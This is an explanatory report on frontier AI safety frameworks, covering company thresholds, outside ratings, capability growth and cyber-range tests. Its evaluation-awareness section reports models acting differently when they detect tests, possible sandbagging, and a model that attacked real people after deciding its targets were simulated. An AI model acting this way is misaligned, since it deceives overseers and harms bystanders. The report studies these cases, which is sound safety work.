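# Are safety frameworks for frontier AI sufficient, and what would a pause to assess them involve?

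## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what would make them sufficient?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The risks are mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Companies began to write these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Legislators now use them as a point of reference, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, so their quality matters beyond the companies that wrote them. One response to doubts about their quality is to propose a pause, a temporary stop to some activity such as training or release, while someone assesses whether the frameworks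 are good enough.

### How developers make a frontier model, and where a check can fall

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In the next stage, pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes mistakes. These strengths are numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The processing power is called compute.

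A pretrained model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as a product. In post-training, developers reward the answers they want and penalise the ones they don't, or they train the model on examples from a narrower field. One post-training method is distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. In the fourth stage, developers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters. People then start to use it, often beginning with the developer's own staff, which is called internal deployment, and later the public. The last stage, monitoring and repair, continues for as long as the model is in use.

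Developers can run safety checks at any of these points. Before pretraining, they can remove dangerous material from the data and estimate what the finished model will be able to do. During training, they can test partly trained versions. The most thorough tests usually come between post-training and release, because the model is then closest to what customers will get.

Release is a late point to start addressing a model's risks, though, because thieves can steal its weights long before then. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A flawed model can also do harm inside the company before release if engineers give it access to their code and computers. Outsiders have only recently begun to examine this internal use. For its *Frontier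 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

How a company releases a model also affects what it can fix later. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model after release. Once the weights are published, it can do neither for copies already downloaded, so its last effective check comes before publication.

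### The if-then logic

Unlike companies in most industries, AI developers often don't know even roughly what a new product will do. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI summit, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked readers to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of having a dangerous new ability, such as supersonic speed. Nobody would want to fit every car with protections against supersonic speed, but somebody should check each new model for it and know beforehand what to do if they find it.

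Frameworks make conditional promises. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it waits if they are not ready. The Carnegie Endowment's primer points out that this form is politically attractive because both people who expect dangerous models next year and people who think they will never come can agree to it. The first group expects the protections to arrive soon, while the second expects to pay for little more than some testing.

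Suppose the threat that worries a company is a criminal gang using the company's next model to cut off a region's electricity. The company's staff work out that the model would need to be able to break into a well-defended industrial network from outside, with no human expert helping. This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from a model. The company chooses a filter that blocks requests for attacks, identity checks on customers who do security work, and storage secure enough that the gang could not steal the model's weights.

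The company can't test its model on a real power grid, so its staff build ten practice networks, somewhat easier than a real one, and decide that success on three will count as an alarm. The distance between the alarm and the threshold is a buffer, which is there because tests miss things and the model will keep improving between tests.

Halfway through training, the model breaks into four of the ten networks. The filter and the identity checks are ready, but the secure storage needs another three months. Under its framework, the company stops training, moves the model to computers with no outside connection, and resumes when the storage is ready. After training, it hires outside hackers to spend several weeks trying to get past the filter and obtain help with attacks, an exercise called red-teaming. The company releases the model if they fail; otherwise, it repairs the filter and the hackers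 try again.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes two thresholds. The first concerns what the model can do, and crossing it triggers extra work. The second concerns how much risk remains once the safeguards are running, and it determines whether training or release may go ahead. Some companies propose to assess the remaining risk with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, and adds that experts still dispute whether it suits general-purpose AI.

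### From one company to twelve

Anthropic (2023) put the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on September 19, 2023. The idea came from METR, then part of a research organisation called the Alignment Research Center. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) laid out what a good policy should contain, including the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe, the protections needed, and the procedures for catching early warning signs. Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic called this perhaps the policy's most notable feature in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, but has since dropped the commitment. The policy is now at version 3.4.

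The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper released ahead of its November 2023 summit, encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI released a framework that December, and Google DeepMind released one the following May.

The larger step came on May 21, 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a second summit, in Seoul, that sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised to assess its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable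 unless reduced, and to explain how it chose them. The companies undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds.

This is a strong promise as written, but it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Of the other eight, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six with no framework, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had instead summarised its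 existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records new or fuller frameworks since then from five leading developers as legal deadlines approached.

### What would count as sufficient

A framework is sufficient if it keeps risk at an acceptable level, but nobody has settled what level is acceptable. Definitions of the disaster to be avoided differ in scale. In its first policy, Anthropic referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and concede that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Most frameworks give no number for the acceptable likelihood of such a disaster, whereas aviation and nuclear power have explicit ones.

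One can still ask whether a framework is adequate for a given level of acceptable risk. Alaga and colleagues split this into whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can judge both.

A company can follow an inadequate framework or fail to follow an adequate one. Suppose the company with the ten practice networks keeps every promise, and a gang then blacks out a region by having the model telephone the grid's staff and talk them out of their passwords. The framework was inadequate because none of the practice networks had staff to telephone, so the tests missed this kind of attack. Now suppose instead that the tests were excellent and the alarm went off, but the chief executive released the model anyway because a rival had launched one that morning. The failure there was in compliance. A clean record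 of compliance is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a broken promise is weak evidence about whether the promise was a good one.

These questions lead to six criteria for judging a framework against later evidence: whether it covers the serious risks, whether its thresholds are measurable, whether its tests detect what they should, whether its safeguards are ready in time, whether its promises bind under competition, and whether outsiders can check. Strength on one criterion generally can't make up for failure on another. For example, good thresholds are no use if the tests can't tell when a model has crossed them.

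A framework doesn't have to cover every harm. The Frontier Model Forum reserves frameworks for harms that are very large, have a credible path from the model to the disaster, go beyond what existing tools already make possible, and could arrive too suddenly to reverse. That excludes some real and present harms, such as sexual images made without consent. It also excludes damage that builds up over many small incidents, which if-then promises don't suit anyway, according to the Carnegie Endowment's primer. Leaving such harms to other policies seems defensible. A framework fails the coverage test when it sets no threshold for a credible route to mass harm, and this failure is hard to avoid for routes that nobody has thought of yet.

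Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A threshold such as "the model gives meaningful help to a would-be attacker" leaves room for almost any conclusion. In the Carnegie Endowment's more precise example, the test is whether advice from the model would give someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. People can dispute that number, but they know what it means. Precision alone isn't enough, because a company could also set the threshold at an exact score on a quiz that has little to do with real attacks.

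Ideally, evaluators would test whether a model had crossed such a line by giving one group of novices the model and a laboratory, giving a second group only the laboratory, and seeing who succeeds. No one can run this experiment, because success would mean a released weapon. Evaluators can instead have people work with a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is simpler. The simpler tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe on that count, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. As models improve and pass more of these tests, the tests stop providing reassurance.

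Even a good test can give misleading results. An evaluator who prompts the model badly will underestimate it, and a model that has memorised similar questions will look more capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues reported that by early 2026 it had also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

The fourth test is about time. Secure storage and reliable filters can take months or years to build, while a new ability may appear during a single training run. A developer therefore has to forecast new abilities, start building safeguards early, and leave a buffer. It also has to know that the safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues found that for models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. Many of those models would have passed a framework that only requires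 a filter to be switched on.

Competition makes these frameworks harder to keep to, because a delay costs money and may give the lead to a less careful company. The Carnegie Endowment's primer says voluntary commitments are unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. It suggests that early frameworks could include an escape clause, which would let a company set its promises aside if a rival who ignores such rules is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause would release the company when the pressure to break its promises is greatest, but without one the company may break them anyway, and less honestly.

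Some companies measure a new model's risk against a fixed standard from the past. Others measure only how much risk it adds to what is already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this second method can let total risk rise gradually. If each company compares its model with a competitor's last release, every increase can look small. A fixed standard avoids this problem, but it holds back companies that keep to it while others go ahead.

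Alaga and colleagues ask that a framework be clear and complete enough for an outsider to understand what the company has promised and why, and that independent people examine both the text and what the company actually does. That examination requires access to confidential test results and to staff, which a published document can't provide. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public where the harm of disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society, but they should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that there were still few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no standard form of external audit.

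## How fast are capabilities advancing, and can testing keep up?

A framework only works if the company finds a dangerous ability and has safeguards ready before the ability does harm. Both get harder as models improve faster. Progress is usually measured by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR publishes the best-known figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best models had time horizons of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

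### How METR measures a time horizon

The method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. Evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly by timing experts at work. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

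P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The hours describe the difficulty of the task and not how long the model works, which is often much less. They also describe a coin flip. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of less than seven hours.

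If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to about 48 during a 90-day review. Over a year it would grow tenfold, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The rise from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a slower doubling time of about 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time humans need for each task as known, although some of those times are based on only a few attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere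 between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time is probably more useful for planning a review.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost regularly with task length, so the problem affects the early part of METR's chart more than the recent part.

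Time horizons do not measure danger. The tasks are largely software problems, and METR did not choose them for their usefulness to attackers. A model with a very long horizon may know little about pathogens, while another may take only seconds to give a weapon-maker a missing fact. The horizon also does not account for a model's safeguards or its tendency to misbehave. The trend is mainly useful for estimating how soon a test result will go out of date.

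### Does the progress carry over to real work?

There is good evidence that faster AI progress in programming and mathematics carries over only partly to other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the measures showing acceleration were concentrated in those two fields. A computer can check answers automatically in both, so developers can easily reward a model for correct ones during training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that can't be checked automatically.

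Epoch AI later tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graders scored the work by hand, giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82 percent of the standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The tasks all came from one organisation, but a 17-point gap between models with similar benchmark scores suggests that the benchmarks don't measure some of the abilities this work requires.

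METR's update also suggests that models perform poorly on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, says METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, they are improving on such hard-to-score tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues found.

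*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents a sharper challenge, comparing projections from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their internal work. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. The criticism applies partly to other people's extrapolation, since the projections use benchmark scores to estimate horizons that METR had not measured. Even so, a thirtyfold gap is hard to explain by method alone, and it is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "three days of a colleague's work".

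This is reassuring about the risk from AI systems running long projects with vague goals, but less so about cyberattacks, because checking whether a break-in worked is about as easy as checking whether a program runs.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Much of AI research is checkable work too, such as making code run faster. If models do enough of it, they could build more capable models, which could then do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement.

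The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusually deep access in October 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3. Outsiders can do little to check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

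A smaller experiment produced a similar figure for a narrower measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it leaves out most of the value of having AI help at all. It also covered only one task, which suits current models.

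None of these sources reports full automation of AI research. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 (Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards) before its release. The evaluators called it a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its framework's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz disputes that decision and cites the estimate of 1.9. A 1.9-fold gain in research work would not double the pace of new models, because experiments still need compute and large training runs still take weeks or months. But it does mean that reviewers can't count on the 3.6-month doubling time staying the same.

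### Tests that models outgrew in 2026

The clearest record of a test falling behind model capabilities comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where evaluators measure how far a model gets with an attack.

In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated takeover of a company network. The takeover has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The network had weak defences and nobody defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended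 system. The model failed at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site.

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon overcame that failure. In AISI's later tests, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. AISI had already shortened its estimate of how long cyber time horizons take to double, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. Newer models then beat the revised projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

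AISI therefore built a much harder range, called Zero Energy. It had stronger security controls and, unlike earlier ranges, no weaknesses planted for a model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that building it took five months, with help from a security firm and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

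The results came out on December 1. By Constantin's account, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

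The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The models still found a way through a hardened network without human help, and AISI thinks this supports OpenAI's rating of both as "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework. At $168 a run, money no longer limits who could try, so any remaining protection has to come from the safeguards and the defenders.

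Harder tests exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". For now, that category gives an upper limit on what the models can do, which Zero Energy no longer does.

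Evaluators can keep building harder tests, but capabilities advance while they build them. At METR's doubling rate, general time horizons grow by a factor of about 2.6 in the five months that Zero Energy took to build. Costs also rise, because longer tasks need longer human trials. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. People still have to write them, since METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed.

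Without harder tasks, the measurements become imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how METR's old task set had nearly run out of sufficiently hard tasks by March. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but after seeing the new estimate she thought this was much too conservative. METR's November figure, measured on harder tasks, was 27 hours, close to her January guess. An interval that wide can mislead even people who know the data well, and it would make it hard for a company to tell which side of a threshold its model was on.

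### Evaluation awareness

Models increasingly recognise tests, and more money and harder tasks don't solve this problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. A model may state its suspicion in its written reasoning, or the suspicion may show up only in its internal activity.

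AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one British government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has also reported that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

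Suppose that evaluators run a model 1,000 times, and that it classifies 960 of those runs as likely tests and behaves perfectly in them. In the other 40 runs, it misbehaves 5 percent of the time, which is two runs. The evaluators would report a misbehavior rate of 0.2 percent. Customers, whose requests don't look like tests, would see a rate of 5 percent, which is 25 times higher. Running the same test more times would make the evaluators more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

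The 96 percent figure doesn't show that this is happening, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still act exactly as it otherwise would, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. The suspicion matters if it changes behaviour, and there is little evidence of how much it does. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that test awareness seemed to shape a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or in which direction.

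A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines reassuring results much more than worrying ones. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. But good behaviour could mean either that the model is safe or that it noticed it was being tested. Low scores on ability tests are also less reliable, though to a lesser degree, because a model that recognises the test could perform below its ability.

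Evaluators should be careful about excusing bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

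Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Both explanations predict good scores, so the scores can't be used to tell which is right.

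## What do the companies' frameworks commit them to, and how do outside reviewers rate them?

A company's safety framework should settle what happens when a test shows that a model is dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each written one, and most of the texts have changed within the past year. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fifth version of the year, took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI uses version 2 of its framework, from 2025, which its *Path to Astra* still applied on September 1. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting this version because it no longer fits the systems OpenAI builds. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. The Future of Life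 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks by June.

In the table below, the entries for Meta and xAI come from that index, except those in the last column. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, studied the 2025 frameworks, and the last column draws on that study.

| Framework | Risks covered | Thresholds | What crossing one triggers | Outside review | Who decides |
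|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Four, mostly in words | Anthropic's own plans; stronger measures are only recommendations to the whole industry | Compulsory for some heavily redacted risk reports; yearly check of procedures | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust |
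| OpenAI, 2 (2025), under revision | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Consultation with outside experts | Leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Misuse; manipulation; misalignment; internal deployment | Critical levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas | Tracked: proportionate assessment and safeguards. Critical: the strictest ones | No independent audit | Unclear who can halt a release against the executives' wishes |
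| Meta (revised by June 2026) | Includes loss of control | Not yet measurable or graded by risk | A pledge to pause that Meta has weakened or dropped | No audit mechanism | No executive risk officer in the 2025 text |
| xAI (revised by June 2026) | Tests leave out AI research | Not tied to binding safeguards | No procedure linking a breach to a release decision | No reply to the index's survey, which asked about outside testing | No executive risk officer in the 2025 text |

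### What the promises amount to

Surprisingly, Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI rates a model as Critical for cyber if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An Anthropic model with the same ability would not, on that basis alone, cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic can add threats to its risk reports, and it deals with some other harms in separate policies. The gap still matters because British government tests fell behind faster in cyber than in any other field in 2026.

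OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open up new routes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs safeguards during development even if the company has no plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, pointed out that OpenAI had promised adequate protections for Critical thresholds but had not yet specified them.

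Anthropic distinguishes its own plans from what it thinks every developer should do. One of its thresholds is a model that can replace the few hundred or so specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to new biological weapons. For such a model, Anthropic promises to keep at least its present protections, extend them to more uses, and search for the most worrying routes to an attack. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that the model would not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if they stole it. This would probably require security around level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

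Google DeepMind's new standard for misuse risks is lower on the same scale. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can show their catastrophic risk is contained, and it has not yet matched them. Outside those cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause, which is much weaker than the pledge it dropped.

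### A threshold that is hard to read

Anthropic has tried hardest to define its threshold for automated AI research, and its definition shows how difficult this is. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and progress looks likely to speed up further.

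Doubling here means getting two years of normal progress in one. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A doubled year would bring a gain of nine times nine, or 81-fold. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double progress.

In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown with other causes. Four months later, the company announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of November 10 in which Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold, but called that conclusion uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be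 true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

Under the policy, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model must go to an outside reviewer. If Anthropic has met the threshold because of models it doesn't have yet, it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable, and therefore which duties now apply.

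Anthropic's rules for outside review are otherwise quite strict. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in the company and needs approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report and allows them to disagree openly.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. This is more outside scrutiny than most developers allow. But METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months after the date it concerned, and models' time horizons double in about that time.

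A reviewer also can't stop a company from going ahead. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They need approval from the board and the trust only when a major part of their case is that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable. OpenAI's leaders can override their Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants removed.

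### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed rating of the documents themselves is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI's researchers completed in December 2025. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

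One of the researchers' 65 criteria is whether a company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic described a similar position in detail and scored 75 percent. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role but didn't describe it properly, so each scored 25 percent. The other eight companies scored zero, so the median was zero. The researchers weighted and combined the scores on all 65 criteria to get an overall result.

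Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted, for every criterion, the best practice already found in any of the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent. The researchers call this score the peer ceiling and also report it separately for each of the four dimensions.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in points |
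|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Risk identification means finding dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Most companies scored near zero on looking for these unknown risks. Analysis and evaluation covers how a company measures danger and how much it will accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining an acceptable level, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Bengio and colleagues also found that frameworks generally lacked numerical limits on risk.

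Treatment covers the safeguards, which the researchers found least developed for loss of control. For that risk, companies mostly described open research problems instead of protections they could deploy. Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

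These wordings make a framework hard to enforce, because a company that promises to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. SaferAI's researchers concluded that the documents worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They also found that companies had weakened some commitments in revisions without clear justification.

### The AI Safety Index

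The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates companies more broadly. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains covering 37 indicators. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

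Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

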